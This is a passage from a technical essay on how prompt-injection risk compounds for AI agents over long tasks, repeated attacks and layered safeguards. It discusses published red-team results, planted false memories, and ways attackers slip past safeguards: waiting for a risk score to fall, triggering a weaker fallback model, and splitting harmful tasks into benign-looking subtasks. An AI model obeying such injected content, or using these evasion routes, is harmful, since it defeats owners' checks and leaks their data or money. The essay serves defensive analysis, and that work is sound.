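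An engineer who knew about both states could still prove a useful bound by counting the intake as a failure. Each step then starts from a clean context and passes on a clean one with probability 98.9%, so at most 1 − 0.989^50 = 42.5% of tasks fail, which is close to the actual rate. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes this kind of reasoning for layers of safeguards. Each layer's probabilistic guarantee has to satisfy the next layer's assumption, and the chain rule of probability combines the guarantees. *CONTINUITY* (2026) sets a similar condition for chains of security controls.

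The 1% is hard to measure, though, because nothing visibly goes wrong when the assistant takes in the planted content. Under the definition in *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), an attack counts as a "sleeper attack" only if the attacker does not achieve their goal during the interaction that plants the content. A log of harmful actions would therefore contain no sign of the attack until a later request triggered it.

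### Errors that compound in imitation learning

Imitation learning has the same problem. If a program learns to drive from recordings of an expert, the recordings contain only situations the expert gets into, so they may never show how to recover from the edge of the road. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the learner's errors can compound once it is in control. If it errs with probability ε in the expert's situations, it can make up to about T²ε mistakes in a task of T steps, compared with Tε if its mistakes were independent.

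*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains why the loss can grow with the square of the task's length, using a learner that never recovers from a mistake. If the learner errs with probability ε at each step, its first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it loses every step from t onwards. With ε = 1%, it loses an average of 10.9 steps out of 50, compared with 0.5 if each mistake affected only one step. Over 100 steps, it loses an average of 37.2.

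The quadratic bound applies to the number of mistakes. The chance of making at least one is still at most Tε, because the learner encounters only situations the expert would until its first mistake. Quadratic growth therefore matters for an agent when the first mistake is harmless and the damage comes later, as in the two-state example, where the failure rate triples between 5 and 10 steps. On longer tasks the rate grows more slowly because most runs with planted content have already failed.

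Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, recovered linear growth in the number of steps T with what amounts to a hybrid argument, where each hybrid follows the learner for the first t steps and the expert afterwards. If ε is the learner's error rate in situations it reaches itself, and a single wrong move adds at most u to the loss if the expert then takes over, the total extra loss is at most uTε. Their training method, DAgger, lets the learner act and asks the expert what it should have done in each situation. For agents, this suggests measuring resistance in contexts the agent itself has produced. The bound is also useful only when u is small, and an expert who takes over after a payment to a thief may not be able to get the money back.

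Quadratic growth can be avoided only under certain assumptions. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid it, even one that can question the expert. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that linear growth is possible from recordings alone if the expert is deterministic, the learner uses one policy for all steps and training minimises the logarithmic loss. Language models share their parameters across steps and normally train on this loss, so the result is encouraging for ordinary mistakes. But it assumes that the learner acts in the same environment that produced the recordings, which an attacker changes.

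### Where in the task the injection arrives

The imitation-learning bounds allow errors to compound but don't show that a model's resistance falls as a task proceeds. In one small experiment, it appeared to rise. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on 20 office tasks, such as finding and summarising a financial report. In each run, only one tool result contained an injected instruction. The attack succeeded in 60% of runs when the instruction was in the first tool result, 20% in the second, 10% in the third, and none in the fourth or fifth.

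Most of this drop occurred because the agent never read the instruction, not because it resisted it. Every task needed at most three tools, and the agent often finished sooner. Only 4 of the 20 runs reached the fourth position.

| Position of the injected instruction | Runs that read it (of 20) | Runs that followed it | Share of readers that followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tool result | 18 | 12 | 67% |
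| Second | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The last column still falls, and Rashidi suggests that harmless earlier results make the injected instruction look out of place. Rashidi notes that the tasks that reach a third tool may differ from the rest, and the counts are too small to settle the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed no injected instruction at any position, but it called no tools in 9 of the 20 runs with the instruction in the first tool result.

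GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and the tasks were far shorter than a month of correspondence. More importantly, each run had only one malicious tool result, so the history before it was always harmless. The accounts assistant's hundredth exposure may follow 99 other malicious tool results. An attacker could also plant instructions at every position. In Rashidi's runs, the attack succeeded in at least one position in 15 of the 20 tasks, but Rashidi did not test all the positions at once.

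### Long contexts and planted memories in current models

Context length alone can change how often attacks succeed. Meta's version of SecAlign on an 8-billion-parameter model, which coped well with ordinary agent tasks, let through at most 1% of attacks on three established benchmarks with short inputs. When Liu and colleagues used the same attack on documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens, 78% succeeded. An attack that impersonated someone in authority, such as a conference organiser, made GPT-5.6 give the attacker's preferred answer in 61% of cases, compared with 8% without any attack. The model read each document in a single pass, so the experiments don't cover agents. But an agent late in a long task also has a long context, and a rate measured in short tests may not apply to it.

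Other 2026 studies follow planted content from one session to the next. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in documents to make assistants store false memories about the user, such as a preference for uploading files to a particular address. They separately measured how often the assistant stored the memory, retrieved it in a later conversation and acted on it. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of tests and Kimi K2.6 in up to 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 memories meant to influence its use of tools. Once an assistant had retrieved a false memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of tests, depending on the model.

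These two stages correspond to the 1% and the 20% in the two-state example, although the rates are per planted document and per later conversation instead of per step. Gadgil and colleagues found the first stage much harder than Pulipaka and colleagues did. In early trials, they could not easily get Claude Code or Codex to overwrite memory files from untrusted content, so they planted the instructions themselves. Part of the difference may be that Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find effective wording. They also tested assistants with built-in memory, while Gadgil and colleagues tested coding agents that use plain text files.

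Li and colleagues tested the same attack goals within one interaction and across two. They ran 1,896 cases on seven models, with another language model simulating the tools. Some models with low attack success rates in a single interaction were still vulnerable when the attack content stayed in the conversation, the memory or a stored skill until a later request. Attack success rates on Gemini 3 Flash exceeded 50% for all three attack strategies.

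Malicious content doesn't reliably lose its effect after harmless interactions. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) reports that poisoned memories often still worked after five such interactions, and that their effectiveness didn't generally decline across agents and scenarios. A model that spots an attack may leave the content in place. In the credit card attack, Opus 4.7 ignored the planted rule and told the user about it, but usually didn't change the file until the user answered, so a weaker model in a later session could still follow the rule.

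### When history helps the defender

A bound that covers every history can be far too pessimistic. In the two-state example, the worst history gives a rate of 20% per step. Applying that rate to all 50 steps gives a limit of 99.999%, but the true figure is 39.4%. The owner learns nothing from that limit, even though the assistant completes most of its tasks safely.

Histories can also lower the rate. In *Safety Does Not Compose*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) ran an agent through a queue of tasks, some of them malicious. They point out that if the rate after every history is at least ε, then at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n of runs fail within n tasks. With an ordinary set of safeguards, 2.9% of runs had failed after 5 tasks and 6.2% after 10. At the pace of the first five tasks, 11% would have failed after 20, but the figure stayed at 6.2%. Wu and colleagues accept that this plateau doesn't fit a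 fixed positive rate at every attempt. They tested one agent model with one run of each case, so the plateau may not be typical.

Gadgil and colleagues saw a larger effect. Opus 4.7 installed the vulnerable package in 70% of trials when that attack came first, but in none when it came after the attempt to expose the user's login key. GPT-5.5's rate dropped from 50% to zero with the same change in order. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the obvious attempt to expose the key made the models more suspicious of later attacks. Haiku 4.5's drop from 80% to 10% when the package attack ran twice is less reassuring, because the package was already installed. In the attack on the login key, Haiku 4.5's rate rose from 60% to 100%, because the first session had left key-reading code in the project and the model treated it as normal in the second.

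An owner can count on a favourable history only if the attacker can't avoid it. Someone who knows how Opus 4.7 behaves would plant the package instruction and leave the login key alone. An attacker can also wait for a safeguard's risk score to fall. In one test by Wu and colleagues, a safeguard blocked risky actions while its score was at least 0.5. The score rose to 0.8 after a suspicious event and shrank by 30% with each quiet task. Every attack failed after one quiet task, when the score was 0.56, but 97% succeeded after two, when it was 0.39.

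The attacker controls only part of the history, since the owner chooses the tasks and honest suppliers write many of the emails. A useful bound would cover only the histories an attacker could bring about, and these may be much milder than the worst imaginable history. Testers can search them for bad cases, but the highest attack success rate they find is only a lower limit on the worst rate, and the union bound requires an upper limit.

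## Measured attack rates under repeated attempts and stacked safeguards

Agent developers now publish the results of large searches for text that hijacks their models. One of the most detailed reports is the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the set of test results that Anthropic published with its model. Its injection tests cover coding, general tool use, web browsing and computer use, in which the model operates a graphical interface.

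### Attempts, scenarios and exposures

A scenario is a fixed test situation with a fixed goal for the attacker. For example, an agent might have to repair a program while the attacker controls one of the files and wants the agent to upload a password. The attacker makes many attempts on each scenario, and the agent starts each attempt with no memory of the others. Testers then report two figures:

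- The attempt-level rate is the share of all attempts that succeed.
- The scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.

Suppose an attacker makes 200 attempts on each of ten scenarios, and 20 of the 2,000 attempts succeed. The attempt-level rate is 1%. The scenario-level rate is 10% if all 20 successes are in one scenario and 100% if each scenario has two. The scenario-level rate also rises with the number of attempts, so it is hard to interpret unless the tester reports that number.

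The accounts assistant has 200 exposures in a month, but no formula converts an attack rate over 200 attempts on one scenario into a rate over those exposures, because the conditions differ. Anthropic's testers let the attacker practise on the test scenarios beforehand, which a thief writing to an unknown firm usually can't do. The assistant also keeps the thief's earlier emails in its context, which can raise or lower its failure rate.

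### Fable 5.1 on the Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan, which runs public competitions in attacking AI models, built an injection benchmark from the entries, with help from the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several model developers. This work included the competition that Dziemian and colleagues described. Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept 1,804 attacks that had worked well across different models. The 37 scenarios involve harm that is hard to undo, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making a payment.

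Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 and 15 attempts. The last column below extrapolates the single-attempt rate to 15 attempts, assuming the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
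| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

For Fable 5.1, the prediction is based on 5 successes in 7,124 runs (0.07%). It matches the reported figure, but this is weak evidence that the attempts were independent. If all five successes had come from one of the 37 scenarios, and each scenario had the same number of runs, the figure for 15 attempts would have been about 0.9%. With so few successes and only 15 attempts, this is almost the same as the figure predicted under independence. The older models had more successes, and their rates for 15 attempts are below those predicted under independence by more than rounding can explain.

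The averages also combine kinds of work with very different attack rates. Attackers given 15 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. The most resistant model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an overall rate of 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic had turned off its injection safeguards for this test, while the other companies' models may have had theirs on.

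A rate of 0.07% is close to the 0.1% assumed for the accounts assistant. If failures were independent, at least one would occur in 13% of months with 200 exposures. But these attacks were not designed for Fable 5.1. Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitions did not target, because targeted models tend to do worse on attacks tailored to them. The benchmark also changes over time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts as 2.0% when the model came out. The later figure is 4.8%, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and tested with different safeguards.

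### Why a few weak scenarios matter

Anthropic tested coding and computer use with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning and human advice. Shade made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. Some runs included safeguard probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like an injected instruction.

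The results below are for models with thinking enabled, meaning they write out their reasoning before acting. The last column is the rate predicted from the attempt-level rate, assuming attempts are independent.

| Model and setting | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken within 200 attempts | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5, coding, with probes | 0.39% | 11 of 40 | 22 of 40 (54%) |
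| Sonnet 5, coding | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5, computer use | 2.50% | 6 of 14 | 14 of 14 (99%) |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Fable 5.1, computer use | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

Only the last row fits the prediction, and it contains just two successful attempts. Five attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in computer use, all in the same scenario. If each had been equally likely to fall in any of the 14 scenarios, the chance of all five falling in the same one would have been about 1 in 38,000.

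Some scenarios are simply much weaker than others. If each attempt on scenario j succeeds independently with probability r_j, the chance of breaking it within k attempts is

1 − (1 − r_j)^k

This curve rises steeply and then flattens. With 200 attempts, raising r_j from 0 to 2% raises the chance of a break from 0 to 98%, but raising it from 2% to 4% adds less than two points. A scenario counts as broken after one success, so further successes concentrated in a few weak scenarios add little to the number broken. For any curve that flattens like this, the average over the scenarios is at most the value of the curve at the average rate (Jensen's inequality). The independence formula, applied to the attempt-level rate, therefore tends to overstate how many scenarios break.

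The figures for Opus 5 with probes are consistent with this explanation. If 29 of the 40 coding scenarios never break and the other 11 account for the whole 0.39% average, each of those 11 breaks on 1.4% of attempts. About 10 of the 40 would then break within 200 attempts, and Shade broke 11.

An attacker who knows which scenarios are weak has much better odds than average. An even chance of success takes 177 attempts at a success rate of 0.39% per attempt, but only 49 at 1.4%. In Fable 5's six weak computer-use scenarios, 5.8% of attempts succeeded, and in the other eight none did. An attacker who could practise on a copy of the system would soon learn which scenarios were weak.

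An attacker can also find weak targets without practising. Anthropic points out that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that summarises them. If the attack succeeds against those agents at an average rate of 2.5%, the expected number of hijacked agents is 25. This holds whether the weakness is spread evenly or confined to a few dozen agents, because expected counts add regardless of correlation, though clustering does change which owners are at risk.

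The owner of the accounts assistant doesn't know whether its work resembles a weak scenario or a strong one. Even a scenario in which all 200 attempts failed could be fairly weak, because if the attempts were independent, the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate is still 1.5%. At 1.5% per exposure, the assistant would fail at least once in 95% of months.

### A stronger attacker on the same scenarios

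Gray Swan trained the Shade attacker in the table on earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged against the new ones. It then built a stronger version for coding, with longer training and a wider variety of attacks. Anthropic ran both versions on the same 40 scenarios, again with 200 attempts on each.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes | Scenarios broken by the stronger attacker, with probes |
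|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

Opus 5's attempt-level attack rate rose from 2.68% against the earlier attacker to 90.93% against the stronger one, with no change to the model or the scenarios. Each rate therefore describes one model against one attacker. Opus 5 resisted the earlier attacker better than Fable 5.1 did, but resisted the stronger one much worse. Turning off Sonnet 5's thinking halved its rate against the earlier attacker, from 0.3% to 0.15%, but doubled it against the stronger one, to 40.30%. A buyer who chose between these configurations using the earlier results could easily have picked the wrong one.

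An attack success rate of zero may not last either. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted all attacks in a constrained coding test, even with 200 attempts and no safeguards. Seven months later, the stronger Shade attacker succeeded in every coding scenario against the newer Opus 5. The tests differed, so these results don't show that the models got worse, and it is more likely that the attackers improved.

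*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) demonstrated the same problem for 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content its developer has forbidden. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for each defence. Such an attack tries several texts against the defended system, keeps those that come closest to working and uses them to write the next batch. Some of the attacks calculated changes from the model's internals, some used reinforcement learning or random search, and some relied on people. Most of the defences failed against more than 90% of these attacks.

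Testing a defence against a fixed set of old attacks gives it an unfair advantage, because its developers can train on similar examples while the attacks stay the same. This is why Anthropic warns that static benchmarks can give false confidence. Adaptive testing removes that advantage only while the testers keep searching for new attacks.

Other companies test with different attackers, so their figures can't be ranked against Anthropic's. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives results for three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, by self-play and found that about 0.05% of its direct injections worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that hid instructions in content an agent processes, 3.77% of attacks worked on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. These are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, and TechRepublic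 cautions against reading them as the probability of a breach in real use.

Newer models do better on the same tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Fable 5.1, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection evaluation, and its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the model more resistant than Opus 5. Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) describes progress in the small Haiku 5.5. Its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, often obeyed the planted memory files that Gadgil and colleagues tested. The Fable 5.1 results describe a superseded model, since Anthropic announced its replacement in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

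PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is a benchmark of long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and says no other known benchmark had done this. The company works in AI security and has a commercial interest in finding successful attacks.

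### Safeguards in layers

If one safeguard fails too often, a developer can add another. Suppose a model obeys an injected instruction with probability a, and a probe misses the instruction with probability b. If the two fail independently, both fail with probability ab. A model that obeys 1% of injections and a probe that misses 10% would together let through 0.1%. In general, however, the right calculation is

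Pr[both fail] = Pr[model obeys] × Pr[probe misses, given that the model obeys]

The probe's miss rate on injections that fool the model can be much higher than its overall miss rate, because an injection that reads like ordinary business correspondence is more likely both to fool the model and to get past the probe.

In Anthropic's results with the stronger Shade attacker, the factor by which probes reduce the attack success rate varies widely between models. Probes cut the attempt-level rate on Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, a fifth of its former value. On Sonnet 5 they cut it from 19.47% to 15.76%, about four fifths of its former value, whereas the same proportional reduction as on Opus 5 would have brought it to 3.9%. Without thinking, Sonnet 5's rate fell from 40.30% to 37.51%, so more than nine tenths remained. A likely explanation is that Sonnet 5 already resists the attacks that probes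 are good at catching, so the attacks that succeed against it are mostly ones the probes miss. The probes might also work differently with different models.

Cutting the per-attempt attack success rate from 90.93% to 18.21% didn't protect any of the 40 scenarios on Opus 5. An attacker needs an average of 1.1 attempts per success at the higher rate and about 5.5 at the lower one, both far below the 200 allowed. Such a cut helps much more if the attacker gets only one attempt, or if the owner can detect and block the attacker after the second.

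Results look better for weaker attacks. Probes reduced the earlier Shade attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 0.39%, and the number of broken coding scenarios from 27 to 11. In computer use, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.07% with and without probes.

How much an added layer helps depends on its quality. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* compared two generations of safeguards against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment. The attack success rate on Claude Opus 4.5 was 8.0% without safeguards, 7.6% with the old ones and 1.4% with the improved ones. For Haiku 4.5, the rates were 12.0%, 11.1% and 2.4%.

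Auto mode, the default permission setting in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, combines the probes, which check what comes into the model, with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both independently to succeed. An attack does have to get past both layers, but this doesn't make their failures statistically independent. In the case of the thief who has taken over a supplier's mailbox, the email contains an ordinary notice about a new bank account, and the resulting payment is made out to a known supplier for a real invoice. The same ordinary appearance could get the attack past both layers.

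Testers therefore have to attack the layers together and count joint failures to check whether the layers fail independently. In the example above, testing each layer alone and multiplying the rates would have given 3.9% for Sonnet 5, about a quarter of the true rate.

### When one safeguard weakens another

Fable 5.1 also has classifiers that block requests related to cyberattacks or biological weapons. When the cyber classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This fallback gives users some answer while keeping the more capable model away from dangerous work. As a result, the model reading the attacker's text may not be the one the user chose.

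In the coding tests with the earlier Shade attacker, Opus 4.8 served 95% of the requests to Fable 5.1 that received a valid response. The attacker succeeded on 9.77% of those, and on none of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The overall rate is a weighted average of the two:

0.95 × 9.77% + 0.05 × 0% = 9.3%

Replacing Fable 5.1 with a perfectly resistant model would have left this figure almost unchanged. With the stronger attacker, the older fallback model handled about 64% of requests and accounted for every successful attack, which implies an attack success rate of about 89% on that model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests without a failure.

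These results are encouraging for Fable 5.1, but the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like cyberattacks, and these may include the most effective injections. The counts don't show how Fable 5.1 would have handled the requests that went to Opus 4.8.

The browser tests show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Without injection safeguards, Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5.1 in 11% of attempts, and 20 of the 29 successful attacks ran on Opus 4.8. By these counts, attacks succeeded in about 17% of the attempts that fell back to Opus 4.8 and in under 1% of those that stayed with Fable 5.1.

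On the Gray Swan benchmark, however, the fallback did not raise the failure rate. One of the 1,653 runs served by the fallback model failed (0.06%), compared with 4 of the 5,471 served by Fable 5.1 (0.07%). The attackers may explain the difference. Gray Swan trained the earlier Shade attacker on previous Claude models, so it had learned what works on systems like Opus 4.8, whereas the benchmark's attacks came from competitions against many companies' models.

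Each part worked as intended. The classifier kept suspicious requests away from the stronger model, and Fable 5.1 resisted the injections it read. The weakness came from the rule connecting them, much as an encryption scheme and a MAC can each be secure on its own but leak the message when they share a key. An attacker who knew about the rule could include text about hacking in an email so that the older model would read the rest. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. For now, the probes reduce Fable 5.1's coding rate from 9.26% to 2.05% against the earlier attacker, fallbacks included.

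### No successes in 110 browser scenarios

Anthropic's most favourable results come from browsing. Its testers built 110 environments that the models had never seen in training and chose them so that the agent always encountered the attack. This avoids a problem in Rashidi's experiment, where the agent often did not read the injected text. A program inside each environment checked whether the injection worked. The attacker made ten attempts per environment.

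Without injection safeguards, 2.64% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 10 of the 110 scenarios. With auto mode, no attempt succeeded on Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and one succeeded on Fable 5 after a fallback to Opus 4.8. Anthropic checked all the successful attacks by hand and found only low-severity cases.

Anthropic also argues that its tests with Shade are much harsher than real attacks, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and each failed attempt makes them more likely to be noticed. It regards the stronger Shade attacker as a useful stress test rather than a forecast, though it plans to make that attacker its main coding benchmark.

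Security researcher Bruce Schneier wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (republished in Willison, 2025). The statement predates the Fable 5.1 tests by more than a year, so it doesn't take their low rates into account. But Schneier was using "secure" in the cryptographer's stricter sense, and by that standard no number of failed attacks guarantees security.

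If the browser test's 1,100 attempts, all of which failed, were independent, the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate would be about 0.27%. At that rate per exposure, the accounts assistant could still fail in 42% of months. But the ten attempts on each environment aren't independent, so the evidence is weaker. Counting environments instead of attempts, the upper limit on the share of similar environments that would break within ten attempts is 2.7%. Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones tested, which Anthropic's testers developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, with no chance to adapt them to auto mode.

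How reassuring these results are depends largely on whether real attackers can practise. They may not know a firm's exact instructions to its assistant, but they can subscribe to the same product, set up a similar assistant and test emails on it without the firm noticing. They don't need an exact copy, since attacks developed on Opus 4.7 still broke 10 scenarios on Fable 5.1 with the safeguards off, and Gray Swan chose its benchmark attacks because they carried over between models. Limited access and the risk of detection probably reduce the number of serious attempts, but neither limits how well a given attempt will work.

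Developers often express similar caution. Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" when it introduced Opus 4.5. OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. That remark is about the model's own misbehaviour, but it applies equally to injection.

An owner can reasonably use the measured rates to choose a product, and the drop from 29 successful browser attacks to none is a good reason to turn on auto mode. But the owner can't use 0% as the per-exposure failure rate in the union bound. The bound requires an upper limit on that rate, which has to come from something other than failed attacks, such as rules that software enforces outside the model.

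## Harmful sequences made of permitted steps

The union bound limits the whole-task failure rate only if every ruined task contains at least one failed step, and some contain none. Suppose the owner lets the accounts assistant open the payroll file, which it needs for checking the firm's bank statement, and also lets it email suppliers. If the assistant opens the file and then emails what it read to a supplier, it leaks everyone's salary. A checker that considers each action separately would correctly approve both, because each is harmless by itself. With no failed steps, the per-step failure rate and the union bound for the month are both zero, despite the leak.

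### Rules about order

A checker that judges each call without regard to earlier ones can only enforce a list of permitted calls, so it allows every sequence of calls on that list. Suppose a pipeline's owner wants to forbid sending email after opening the payroll file, but allow either action alone and allow sending email before opening the file. No list of permitted calls can enforce this rule, because any list that contains both calls allows them in either order. The owner has to block one of the calls and lose a useful function, or accept that the agent could leak payroll data.

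Reading the email's text helps in some cases, since a checker can recognise a table of names and salaries. But a bare column of figures could be salaries or invoice totals. To tell which, the checker would need to know where the assistant got them, and the email doesn't contain that information.

The checker therefore has to keep a record of earlier steps. A single bit, set when the assistant opens the payroll file, is enough to enforce the owner's rule. *ToolSafe* (2026), which presents a guard for agents' tool calls, defines its check as a function of the proposed call, the user's request and every earlier action and result. Under that definition, emailing the supplier after opening the payroll file is a failed step, and the formulas for history-dependent rates apply again.

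Checking every pair of tools isn't enough either. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a minimal example in which anyone who has two particular capabilities can obtain a third, forbidden one. An agent with only one of the two can't reach it, but two agents with one each can reach it together. A diagram of links between pairs of capabilities can't express this, because the rule needs both at once. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case with three tools. One may run in network zones A and B, another in B and C, and the last in A and C. Any two share a zone, but no zone admits all three.

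### Chains of innocent tool calls

In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) measured how often agents carry out harmful sequences of ordinary-looking calls. In one example, an agent archives a document, deletes the original as a duplicate, and later clears out old archives, which destroys the only copy. Their software planned chains of two to six calls, ran each one in a simulated environment to confirm that it worked, and wrote plausible user requests leading up to the last call. This produced 483 test cases in areas such as banking, travel and office work.

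Eight agents, built on models such as GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3, completed the harmful goal in 91.2% of cases on average, within three requests. Magistral Small had the lowest rate, 77.8%, because it was sometimes not capable enough to finish the task. The judging model rated fewer than 2% of the requests as harmful, and the agents refused fewer than 4%. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

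The chain accounts for only part of that success. In the 390 cases compared, the agents complied 72.8% of the time when the testers made only the final request, and 95.1% of the time with the full chain. By design, only the last call in each chain does harm, so a good enough check on that call might have stopped many of the attacks.

The attacker in these tests also had unusual advantages. It spoke to the agent directly, knew the tools and the data, and could supply a made-up conversation in which the agent had already carried out the earlier steps. On real tool servers, where the attacker saw only the tools' descriptions, attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded in 35.5% of 32 tasks, compared with 12.5% for an attacker without prepared chains.

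Li and colleagues then tried defences that work through the agent's instructions. Telling GPT-4.1 to weigh harms and benefits over the whole conversation before each call cut the attack success rate on the first request from 87.4% to 58.6%. By the third request, the rate had risen to 86.7%, close to the 93.4% without a defence. Guidelines distilled from earlier attacks worked better, with a rate of 78.1%. The model could see every earlier step in all these tests, so seeing the history doesn't ensure that a model will recognise the harm.

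### Requests split into subtasks

An attacker can also submit the pieces of a harmful task in separate requests that show no connection to one another. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, built a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks, such as tampering with invoices or audit logs, and had GPT-4o split each into about six subtasks. Three guard models, classifiers trained to flag harmful text, labelled about 97% of the subtasks benign when given them one at a time. If flags were independent, a guard with a 3% chance of flagging each subtask would flag at least one subtask in 17% of six-part tasks. Leading agents often refused the complete tasks but refused the subtasks far less often.

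In some cases the agent itself splits the task. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studies requests from an employee with ordinary access. In one, the employee asks for live customer figures that board members can see on their own devices. The planning model splits this into three subtasks, which extract the customer records, reformat them, and publish them to an outside dashboard. Each subtask is routine, but together they put personal data outside the company without the approval that company policy requires. Of 14 such requests in finance, security and human resources, 10 (71%) led to plans that broke policy.

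The paper's abstract adds that every subtask passed six independent families of classifier. The detailed results are less tidy.

| Classifier | Flags on the 14 attack plans | Flags on 8 harmless plans |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-7B | 0 of 42 subtasks | 0 of 24 subtasks |
| KoalaAI | 0 of 42 subtasks | 0 of 24 subtasks |
| ToxBERT | 0 of 42 subtasks | 0 of 24 subtasks |
| Aegis | 0 of 42 subtasks | 0 of 24 subtasks |
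| WildGuard | 16 of 42 subtasks | 7 of 24 subtasks |
| PromptGuard | 11 of 14 plans | 8 of 8 plans |

Only LlamaGuard-7B and KoalaAI determined whether a subtask passed. WildGuard flagged 38% of the subtasks in attack plans and 29% of those in harmless ones, which is little better than chance. PromptGuard, which detects injected instructions, was run on whole plans and flagged every harmless one. So none of the six could tell the harmful plans from the harmless ones.

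The 71% figure depends on two language models acting as judges. One scored each plan against a policy rubric and found a violation in all 14, but it also found violations in 5 of 14 rewritten requests that complied with the policy. The other, which had to cite the exact clause a plan broke, confirmed 10 of the 14. Ahad and colleagues classify one of those 10 as a violation visible in a single subtask, which leaves nine that fit their description of the attack.

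### Can a better subtask classifier close the gap?

Ahad and colleagues say they have proved that no improvement to a classifier that sees one subtask at a time can close the gap. Their proof uses a fragmentation score:

FS = 1 − (the highest score that any classifier in use gives any subtask)

FS equals 1 when every classifier scores every subtask at zero. The paper's first theorem states that a plan gets past all classifiers with blocking threshold τ exactly when FS > 1 − τ. This only restates the definition, since the condition means that the highest score is below τ. The second theorem considers a plan with FS = 1 that a judge of whole plans calls unsafe. It concludes that each subtask is safe but the plan is not, and that improving the subtask classifiers would not help.

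The last part doesn't follow, because FS is calculated from the classifiers in use, and a better classifier would produce new scores that could bring FS below 1. The theorem shows only that these classifiers missed these plans. The paper's own data suggest that a better one might have caught them, because a language model asked to look for violations in single steps reported one in each of the 14 plans. Ahad and colleagues acknowledge that the harmful steps were not invisible. They attribute the different results to the classifiers reacting to surface wording, while the language model reasons about meaning.

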